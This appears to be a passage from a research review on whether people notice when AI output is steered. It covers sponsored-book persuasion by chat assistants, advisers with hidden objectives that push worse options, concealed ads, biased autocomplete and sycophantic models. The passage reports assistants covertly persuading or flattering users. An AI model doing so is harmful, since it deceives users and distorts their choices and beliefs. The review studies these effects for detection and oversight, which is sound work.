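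The last candidate is the strength of an intervention inside the model. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, changed the emotional tone of a small open model's writing. They averaged the model's internal activity over Reddit comments that expressed a particular emotion and subtracted its average activity for other emotions. As the model wrote, they added a multiple of this difference to its activity. A larger multiple means a stronger intervention, and they used eight settings from 0 to 0.35. The 190 participants rated how strongly each text expressed each of six emotions, on scales from 0 to 7.

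Steering strength can be set exactly, but equal increases don't produce equal changes for readers. Moving from 0 to 0.05 raised the average joy rating of texts steered toward joy from 2.57 to 3.46. The same step toward disgust raised the disgust rating only from 0.75 to 0.78, although it reached 4.86 at the top setting. Steering toward surprise didn't raise the surprise rating at any setting. Strong settings also made the writing harder to understand. Texts steered toward disgust fell from 5.83 to 2.77 on a seven-point scale of comprehensibility, so a reader might detect the steering from garbled sentences without noticing the emotion. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar problem with personality traits. As steering strength increased, automated graders' scores for the intended trait rose and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. The same setting may also have a different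 effect in another model, and it can't be used to compare this kind of steering with steering through a sponsor's instructions.

Panel judgments are the best of these measures for the horizontal axis because only they can cover every form of steer. Researchers could also record the other measures to learn which features of a text people respond to.

### One text or two

Even with a good scale, there would be no single threshold for noticing a steer, because the threshold depends on whether the reader has another text to compare. Someone who reads only a steered answer that leaves out the kettle's faults has to know, or guess, that the kettle has faults, whereas someone who also reads an unsteered answer to the same question can see what is missing.

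Signal detection theory can show how much this might matter. Suppose that a steer adds an amount Δ to the evidence of bias in a text, and that this evidence varies randomly from text to text with standard deviation σ. It also varies with the subject, since an honest review of a superb kettle sounds more like an advert than an honest review of a mediocre one. Let τ be the standard deviation of this second kind of variation. Two answers about the same kettle share it, so it cancels out when a reader compares them. Nothing cancels it for a reader with one answer. The sensitivities are

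d′ with two texts = Δ/σ and d′ with one text = Δ/√(σ² + τ²).

If τ is twice σ, a figure chosen for illustration, sensitivity with one text is lower by a factor of √5, so a steer would have to be about 2.2 times as large to be equally detectable without a comparison. A steer at the forced-choice threshold would have a d′ of only 0.43 for a reader with one text. If half the answers were steered, a reader with no tendency toward either response would judge 58% of all the answers correctly.

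A comparison shows only which text leans further, so if both lean the same way, the milder one may pass as neutral. Readers with only one text must rely on their own sense of what is neutral, which may be off. Psychologists call the point where someone sees no lean either way the point of subjective equality. It is separate from the just-noticeable difference, because a reader may be sensitive to small changes and still have a neutral point in the wrong place. For example, a committed supporter of a party might detect very small shifts in political text but see a text that leans toward that party as balanced. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) applied both concepts to the biases of AI models.

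### No full curve for bias yet

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that measures a full psychometric function for people noticing bias in AI output. Such a study would test several strengths of bias, measure how often people detect each one, and include unsteered outputs for comparison.

Diallo and colleagues came closest, because they used eight steering strengths and included unsteered texts. But they studied emotional tone rather than bias, and they asked for ratings rather than testing detection. We can still roughly estimate d′ from their results if we treat each rating as a measure of the evidence a reader had. For joy, the smallest step moved the average rating by 0.34 standard deviations. The average joy rating peaked at 4.63, which is 0.83 standard deviations above the unsteered texts. This is still below the d′ of 0.95 that corresponds to 75% correct in a forced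 choice. A person comparing two versions of one text would probably do better than this suggests, because the standard deviations include differences between people and between writing tasks. Individual ratings were also inconsistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single person's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for every emotion except surprise, where it was 0.05.

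Other experiments share part of the design but don't test graded strengths. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each made 200 comparisons between texts, but the texts came from different steering methods, each at its most effective setting. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an overall d′ for readers who marked biased words, but not a d′ for each strength of bias. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of people reported bias when the assistant was trying to persuade them and 14.6% when it was also hiding its intent. Those two conditions differed in technique as well as strength, so the results don't show how detection changes with strength alone.

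### An experiment that would find a threshold

Researchers could measure a threshold with existing methods. They might start with 60 shopping questions, each about two products that experts consider equally good. For each question, a model would write one even-handed answer and six that push one product with increasing strength, from barely to blatantly. The favoured product should vary at random so that participants can't learn which brand to suspect. A separate panel, given all the facts about both products, would use best–worst scaling to score how far each answer leans. The panel would also score the even-handed answers, in case the model favours one product without being steered.

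Each participant in one group would see 24 pairs of answers, four at each strength, and have to choose which answer in each pair pushes a product harder. One answer in every pair would be even-handed. With 200 people, there would be 800 judgments at each strength, enough to measure a 75% success rate to within about 3 percentage points. Judgments from the same person tend to be similar, though, so they provide less information than judgments from different people. It would be reasonable to recruit 300 people to allow for this.

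A second group would see one answer at a time and say whether it was steered and how confident they were. Half of each person's 24 answers would be even-handed, to measure the false-alarm rate, and the other half would include two at each strength. About 600 people, with the same allowance, would be enough to estimate d′ at each strength to within about 0.1. If a comparison text gave readers no special help, forced-choice accuracy would be Φ(d′/√2), using the d′ from this group. Any accuracy above that prediction would show how much the comparison text helps.

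Averaging many people produces a flatter curve than most of them have individually, because their thresholds differ. Finding each person's own threshold would take many more trials, and trials are slow when people have to read text. Tarasi and colleagues showed each checkerboard for a twentieth of a second and could run 200 trials in a block. Diallo and colleagues' participants took an average of 65 minutes to rate 48 texts. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* simulates staircases with 50 trials per person and uses the first 20 only to get near the threshold. Fifty pairs of texts would take more than two hours at the pace of Diallo and colleagues' participants.

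Both groups would know that they were looking for bias, unlike most people who ask a chatbot for advice. A third group would therefore use the assistant for an ordinary shopping task, read a single answer and learn only afterwards that the study was about bias. Each person would give only one judgment, so this group would have 3,200 people, with 800 at each of three strengths of bias and 800 who read even-handed answers. That is fewer than Zhao and colleagues recruited for their Turing test. The difference between this group's d′ and the second group's would show how much detection depends on being told to look.

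## Do people notice when advice is steered toward a worse or paid-for option?

The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to that third group. Most participants thought they were just choosing a book, and the researchers asked only afterwards whether they had noticed any bias. The experiment is large and measures what people chose separately from what they noticed, but it doesn't test a series of bias strengths.

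### Shoppers and sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States in early 2026. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. A fifth of the books on display were randomly chosen to be "sponsored", so on average they were no better or worse than the others. Shoppers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

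Salvi and colleagues compared five groups of about 400 people. The first used an ordinary search page, where two sponsored books topped every list of ten. The second talked to an assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally. For the third group, the assistant also tried to talk people into the sponsored book. This "open" persuasion was still covert in that nobody told the shoppers about it, but the assistant didn't try to hide it. The fourth group got the same persuasion with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels. In the fifth, the assistant tried to persuade people without their noticing. The researchers divided each chat group among five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

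After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who had were asked which books the system had favoured.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
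| Chat, open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column combines the two before it. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave zero to everyone who reported no bias. Under open persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 17.9%. About 95% of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the 78 people in 100 who reported no bias, and the rest comes from people who named books that weren't sponsored.

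The chat format itself made little difference. People who used the neutral assistant chose sponsored books 4.4 percentage points more often than people who used the search page, which could be chance. Open persuasion added another 34.4 points, so it must have changed the choices of at least 34 shoppers in 100, but only 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if the assistant swayed all 22, it also swayed at least 12 in 100 who reported nothing. The real number is probably higher, because some of the 22 must have resisted. The same subtraction gives no minimum for concealed persuasion, which changed about 14 choices in 100 while 15 people in 100 reported bias. But about 11 in 100 reported bias even when the assistant described every book neutrally, so the people who reported bias and the people the assistant swayed probably weren't all the same people.

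Shoppers may also have been looking for the wrong signs. They were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. Superlatives had no measurable link to their choice, but they were so common for sponsored books that there was little variation to analyse. These are only associations, because the models selected which techniques to use in each conversation. If the techniques did affect choices, a shopper watching for effusive praise would miss much of the persuasion.

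The results for the labelled group are harder to interpret, because 60% reported no bias even though they had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. Some shoppers may instead not have considered promotion biased if the shop had announced it. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels. This difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect.

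Few people changed their decision after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Before the reveal, 38% of the open-persuasion group had kept their book instead of taking a dollar. Of the roughly 150 people who kept it, 26 then switched to the dollar, and 5 people switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created real conviction. They may be right, but the test doesn't measure conviction among the 62% who had already taken the dollar.

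### Estimating shoppers' sensitivity

Salvi and colleagues don't report d′, but a rough value can be calculated from their percentages. The share of each persuasion group that reported bias gives the hit rate, and the 10.7% of the neutral-assistant group that did so gives the false-alarm rate:

open persuasion: d′ = z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 + 1.24 ≈ 0.48

concealed persuasion: d′ = z(0.146) − z(0.107) = −1.05 + 1.24 ≈ 0.19

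The average lie detector's d′ of 0.24 falls between the values for open and concealed persuasion. The 95% ranges are roughly 0.27 to 0.69 for open persuasion and −0.03 to 0.41 for concealed persuasion. Because the second range includes zero, shoppers may not have been able to detect concealed persuasion at all by this measure.

The hit rate is low partly because shoppers were reluctant to report bias. Their criterion for open persuasion was about 1.0, well above the neutral value of zero. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, they would have reported bias in 59% of the persuasion sessions, but also in 41% of the neutral ones.

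Every group saw some promotion, so these figures measure how well people told persuasion from mere placement. The calculation counts a false alarm even when someone correctly noticed that the neutral assistant kept putting certain books first. The books people named help correct for this. Suppose people who noticed the promotion named only sponsored books, and everyone else who reported bias was guessing and named sponsored books 20% of the time. Then about 2 people in 100 noticed the placement and 8 in 100 raised a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, d′ rises to about 0.62 for open persuasion and 0.33 for concealed persuasion.

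Under the same assumption, about 17 shoppers in 100 actually noticed the open persuasion and 9 in 100 noticed the concealed kind. Concealment roughly halved detection without eliminating it. This fits Salvi and colleagues' tests, in which detection accuracy was significantly higher in the concealed group than in the neutral group, although the share reporting bias was not significantly higher. These figures also suggest that a minority of shoppers saw the persuasion clearly and most saw nothing, rather than all of them sensing it faintly. A single d′ describes that pattern poorly.

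The estimates have other weaknesses. Salvi and colleagues ran the concealed condition about two weeks after the neutral one, with new participants. Each person gave only one answer, so d′ had to be calculated by pooling people, which tends to lower it when their criteria differ. The researchers found no reliable differences between the five models, but with about 80 people per model in each group, they could have detected only large ones.

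### Seeing a product without seeing an advert

A user can notice a product in an answer without realising it is an advert. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. People used it for writing, planning and anything else they liked, and products came up about eight times in an average conversation. In the groups that received adverts, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer thought they were adverts. One participant writing a story noticed a mention of Marvel but considered it relevant. Another said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions".

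These reactions were reasonable. An honest assistant also names brands when someone asks for a meal plan or an online course, so a brand name is weak evidence of steering. An advertised product would not otherwise have come up, but a user who sees only one answer can't compare it with a version without the advert. Some experienced chatbot users recognised the adverts immediately. One compared the advertising with what they remembered of other chatbots and called it "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". That comparison would become less useful if adverts became common in chatbots.

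Tang and colleagues showed some participants a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of answers that contained adverts. About half of these participants said they hadn't noticed the link, and almost none clicked on it.

In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts highest for credibility and helpfulness among the six versions tested, above the versions without adverts. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that the adverts made people unhappy with the answers. Many participants nevertheless said that the chatbot had influenced them and affected their decisions.

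### When the promoted option is worse

A shopper steered to a random book may enjoy it as much as any other, but when an assistant promotes a clearly worse option, users can look for flaws in the option as well as bias in the wording.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people decisions with four options, one of which was the best under the circumstances described. Some people faced financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, where the inferior options included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Others faced emotional decisions, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend, where the inferior options included avoidance and self-blame. People rated the options, talked to one of three AI advisers, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral,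 another had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and the third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics.

In the financial decisions, people switched to an inferior option in 61% of cases with the second adviser and 60% with the third. In the emotional decisions, they switched in 42% of cases with either of these advisers, compared with 13% with the neutral one. The preprint gives the neutral adviser's financial figure as 28% in its results but 36% in its abstract. *PNAS* published a revised version in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that preferences in that version moved toward the inferior options by as much as 38 points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional decisions. The hidden objective had a large effect, although its exact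 size depends on the version.

Most people still called these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% did so for the second adviser and 79% for the third, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, since someone can suspect an adviser's motives and still find the conversation helpful.

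Comments people made without being asked about motives are better evidence. Among those who discussed financial decisions, 13% of people with the second adviser (about 5 of 38) and 29% with the third (about 11 of 38) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Nobody with the neutral adviser did. These counts are too small for a reliable d′. With no false alarms among about 40 people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%, which would give a d′ of 0.9 for the third adviser. If the rate were 1%, d′ would be 1.8. Both values are well above the estimates for book shoppers, perhaps because the promoted products were visibly worse. In the emotional scenarios, 8% and 10% mentioned such signs, compared with 3% for the neutral adviser, and these differences could easily be chance.

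The influence tactics did not reliably make the third adviser more persuasive than the second. They may have made more people suspicious of it, although the difference was only about six people. If that difference is real, an overseer who looks for known tactics would catch the third adviser and miss the second, which was just as effective.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not reduce its influence. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

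Manipulated evidence can have an even larger effect. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers planted false sources for an assistant to find and instructed it to reframe the evidence. People who used it made correct decisions up to 50 percentage points less often. The drop was smaller, up to 28 points, when AI agents made the decisions on people's behalf. Neither result directly measures whether people noticed the manipulation, because they might have sensed that something was wrong without being able to work out which answer was right.

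### Stronger and weaker bias in hiring

If people reject advice once they notice that it is biased, they should follow a strongly biased assistant less closely than a mildly biased one. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues comes closest to testing this at several levels of bias. They asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants saw five men at a time and chose three to interview. Two of the men were white, and two shared another race or ethnicity (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were equally qualified. The fifth lacked qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

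Wilson and colleagues varied the racial bias of a simulated AI that recommended job candidates. In the neutral condition, it recommended one white candidate and one candidate of another race. Under severe bias, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderate bias imitated the preferences of real language models. For example, when white and Black candidates were compared for high-status jobs, 83.5% of recommendations favoured white candidates. The researchers also reversed the direction of each bias for some participants.

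People chose candidates from both groups equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. With moderate bias, their choices closely matched the AI's. With severe bias, they still followed it about 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that unless bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

Someone who follows a bias may still have noticed it. The university's account suggests that some people may have recognised the severe bias, but not strongly enough to counteract it. The remaining 10% could also come from people who preferred a particular résumé or didn't pay attention to the recommendations. Some participants were influenced by the recommendations even though they rated them as poor or unimportant.

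The task also gave people little to detect. Each participant saw only one screen at each level of bias, which isn't enough to reveal an 83.5% preference. Even the severe version only recommended two candidates from the same group, which a fair system choosing two of the four at random would do a third of the time. And because people had to pick three candidates, someone who accepted both recommendations would normally still invite one qualified candidate from the other group. Any single shortlist could therefore look balanced, even though the bias was severe across hundreds of them. A recruiter who used the same system every day would have more evidence of bias, provided they looked back over past shortlists.

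### Whether repeated exposure helps

Regular users might learn from experience which assistants to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each before giving their final answers. Over the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion showed how much participants had come to trust it.

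People learned how reliable an assistant was only when they were told the correct answer after each discussion. With this feedback, an assistant that had been helpful persuaded them 67% of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without it, even after four conversations, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference.

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, rather than coming to trust it gradually, and became more cautious only when feedback exposed its errors. Users may therefore learn little from long experience with an assistant that seems helpful, since they would have trusted it anyway.

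The effect of feedback matters because people who take steered advice seldom get any. A researcher can reveal the answer to a physics question five minutes later, but most advice can't be checked that way. A shopper who enjoys a sponsored book learns nothing about the books they passed over. Someone who leaves an interesting job for a better-paid one won't find out how staying would have gone. Even a buyer who is disappointed by a recommended kettle learns little about the assistant, since an honest recommendation can also turn out badly.

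Steered advice repeatedly favors the same option, unlike a series of unrelated errors, so a customer could in principle notice that one seller keeps coming first. With the kettle assistant, a customer who already suspected the right seller and kept count would need about eight conversations to reach a d′ of 0.95, and few people buy that many kettles. Someone who asks the same assistant for news or restaurant suggestions every day would have more chances to notice a pattern, but they would still need to know what to count.

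Jones and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people did adapt to advisers without feedback, for instance when an adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. So people may be able to recognise bad advice in subjects they know well. That would help a doctor reading a biased summary about a familiar drug more than a patient reading the same one. It wouldn't help either of them notice a steer between equally good options, because neither option is wrong.

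### Low stakes and no reason to look

One objection to these experiments is that participants had little to lose, and so little reason to study the assistant's wording. The decisions in Sabour and colleagues' study were hypothetical, and Wilson and colleagues' participants weren't going to work with the people they shortlisted. Salvi and colleagues offered a real choice, but the books cost $7.40 on average, and nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen.

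Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but care helps only if checking can reveal the bias. Someone spending a month's salary can compare prices, read reviews and ask a friend. The experiments deliberately prevented some of this. Salvi and colleagues told shoppers not to look up the books elsewhere, and Jones and colleagues barred outside sources. An outside check would quickly expose a fitness tracker that doesn't exist. It would help much less against an assistant that favours one of several good books, because every check would confirm that the book was good. The objection about stakes therefore applies more strongly to Sabour and colleagues' results than to Salvi and colleagues'.

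Participants also had no reason to suspect the assistant. This makes the results a poor guide to auditors, who are looking for bias, but the setup is realistic for users, who usually ask a chatbot for advice to save effort. Giving people a reason for suspicion had mixed results. The warning and labels raised the share of shoppers who reported bias from 22% to 40%, but more than half of the warned group still chose a sponsored book. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the bank's disclosed interest did not change how much the chatbot influenced people.

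Some features of the experiments probably made detection easier than in ordinary use. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception and then asked them directly about bias, both of which would encourage suspicion. The promotion was also very frequent. The sponsored book came first in every new set the assistant showed, and Tang and colleagues' chatbot included an advert in every answer where the product was even remotely relevant. A company that wanted to avoid notice could promote its products less often, such as in one conversation out of ten.

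Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to expensive purchases or to long-term use of an assistant, which could make people more trusting or more sceptical. An experiment could test the first point by using the same assistant to sell a $7 book and a $700 laptop, and letting half of the shoppers for each product search the web. That would separate the effect of caring more about the purchase from the effect of being able to check the advice.

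## Do people notice slanted opinions and flattery?

Readers can't look up whether social media is good for society the way a shopper can check whether a fitness tracker exists. When an AI leans to one side of such a question, they have little to judge it against except their own opinion, which strongly affects whether they notice the slant.

### An autocomplete tool with a point of view

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research by asking 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, in a mock online discussion, about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction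 to explain why social media is good, and the other group's had one to explain why it is bad. In early tests, the model had tended to go along with people who argued firmly against its assigned view, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before each participant's latest sentence.

The assistant was deliberately given a strong slant. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the assigned side and only 8% were balanced. When it completed a sentence the participant had started, the share supporting that side fell to 62%.

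The assistant changed what people wrote and, to a lesser extent, what they thought. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts, because people who spent four to six minutes writing, more than enough time for five sentences, were still significantly affected.

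Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the assistant's suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said no, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. More than half of the people who held the opposite view still said yes. People were also poor judges of the assistant's influence on them. About a third of those who agreed with it said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with only about a fifth of those who disagreed.

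These figures don't give a d′, because nobody used an even-handed assistant. The question also asks about two qualities at once, so someone who thought the suggestions were one-sided but sensible might still have agreed that they were "reasonable and balanced".

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended the method to more divisive topics in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reported two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three-quarters of participants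 called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced.

People didn't have to use the suggestions to be influenced by them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that roughly 30% of participants accepted none, and that their attitudes shifted too. This group selected itself, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started further from the assistant's position, which should have made a shift toward it harder to find.

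Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people the same biased points as static text. The static text influenced people less than the autocomplete suggestions did, which suggests that part of the effect comes from working the assistant's views into one's own writing. Psychologists have long argued that people partly infer their opinions from what they say. Someone who has just typed three reasons to abolish the death penalty may conclude that they oppose it more than they had thought.

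That mechanism may also explain why warnings failed. The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the assistant's influence. A warning beforehand doesn't identify which suggestions are biased or supply the arguments the assistant left out. Participants warned afterwards have already put the assistant's argument in their own words.

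### A slant you agree with looks neutral

On the d′ scale, the gap between 10% and 30% in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment is z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 0.76. Disagreeing with the assistant made its slant more apparent by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is not far below the forced-choice threshold of 0.95. The gap comes entirely from differences between readers, since the assistants had the same instructions whether or not a participant agreed with them.

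The gap is probably somewhat inflated. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask people what they had believed at the start, so that they wouldn't commit to a view before writing. Participants whom the assistant had persuaded might wrongly remember having agreed with it all along, which would move some of the people who noticed least into the group that agreed.

The rest has at least three possible explanations. One is that the reader's neutral point, or point of subjective equality, lies toward their own side. Another is that the reader notices that the suggestions all point one way but considers this accurate. A person who believes that the harms are real and the benefits trivial won't describe a list of harms as unbalanced. This is a disagreement about what balance requires, so noticing the slant more readily wouldn't resolve it.

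The third explanation is specific to autocomplete, where a good tool continues the user's own argument. If someone has written two sentences about cyberbullying, a fair assistant will probably suggest a third, and so will one instructed to criticise social media. When users already agree with the bias, the biased and unbiased tools may therefore produce nearly the same text, so even a perfect observer would find little difference. Only users who argue against the bias see suggestions that contradict their argument.

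Partisans can also see bias in fair news coverage. In 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers of the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut each thought it was biased against their own side, a pattern called the hostile media effect. In signal detection terms, partisans produce false alarms when the text is fair, and the writers in Jakesch and colleagues' study who agreed with the slant produced misses. Both errors would occur if people's idea of neutral were shifted toward their own views.

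This affects how strongly a complaint indicates a slant. Suppose making the assistant fair would lower the evidence of a slant by half a standard deviation for everyone. The share of opponents who complained would fall from 30% to 15%, and the share of supporters from 10% to about 4%. Opponents would complain more often, but a supporter's complaint would be stronger evidence of a slant because the supporters' rate would fall by a larger proportion.

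By this reasoning, the most informative result in a large American study of chatbots is that Democrats, like Republicans, thought nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed people anonymised answers to political questions and asked them to compare the answers' partisan slant. They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

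The hostile media effect can explain why Republicans would see a left-wing slant in a neutral answer, but not why Democrats would. People saw less of a slant when models were instructed to be neutral. The drop was largest among Republicans, as expected if a slant is most visible to the people it goes against.

These results don't show that ordinary users notice slant. The participants knew they were judging slant and had another answer to compare, while Jakesch and colleagues' writers had neither advantage. Each person also made only about 18 judgments, and the findings are averages over thousands of people. Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that the answers were biased by an external standard either. Many Americans had heard that chatbots lean left, and hiding the models' names wouldn't remove that expectation.

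### Checking text about one's own opinion

Readers can miss a slant because they don't know what a neutral text would say. People checking whether a paragraph expresses their own opinion should be better placed to notice one, because they know that opinion better than anyone else. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested people in this position in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

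Researchers gave each of 1,501 British adults three political propositions. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them based on the rating, the list of reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which paragraph they would use to explain that opinion to someone else.

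Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and usually very lightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Other people got a different impression from the AI's version. Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 readers rate the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They excluded cases in which the writer preferred their own version. They also asked the writers how acceptable various changes would be. The table shows some of the changes in readers' average ratings. Both columns use scales of 0 to 100.

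| How the AI's version came across | Change in readers' ratings | How acceptable writers found such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The AI also made writers seem more confident, more optimistic, less angry and much more educated. All three models changed impressions in broadly the same direction. The distortions were largest when the AI worked from only a rating or a list of reasons, but they remained when it had the writer's full paragraph and was told to improve it.

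Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they approved text that did. They may not have noticed the exaggeration, or they may have accepted it for the sake of clearer prose. To find out which, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference.

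The experiment shows that knowing about the general tendency isn't enough. It leaves open whether writers could see the exaggeration in their own paragraph, because the notice didn't identify which paragraphs or sentences were affected. They may have believed the notice but mistakenly thought their own paragraph was fine.

The distortions were small enough for that to be plausible. Readers' ratings of how confident a writer seemed rose by 7.8 points, roughly a third of their standard deviation of about 22 points. Ratings of extremity shifted by fewer points. Differences of this size are clear across ten thousand readers, but a single reader comparing two paragraphs would often misjudge which was more confident or more extreme.

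In a third experiment, the researchers had the AI write several drafts and used a statistical model, trained on the readers' ratings, to select the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%, and the selected drafts seemed less confident and less clear. Readers tend to see confident, clear statements as more extreme, so it may be hard to give writers the confidence and clarity they like without the exaggeration they dislike.

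AI-assisted paragraphs also persuaded new readers more than paragraphs the writers wrote on their own. This advantage came from the paragraphs with large distortions, while those with small distortions were no more persuasive than human writing.

### Flattery

A flattering assistant agrees with every user, so its users are all like the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment whose assistant agreed with them. Only a tenth of those participants reported an imbalance.

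*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree too readily, in advice about personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

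In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering version of the AI rated their own behaviour about one point higher on a seven-point scale from wrong to right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the experiment with imagined disputes.

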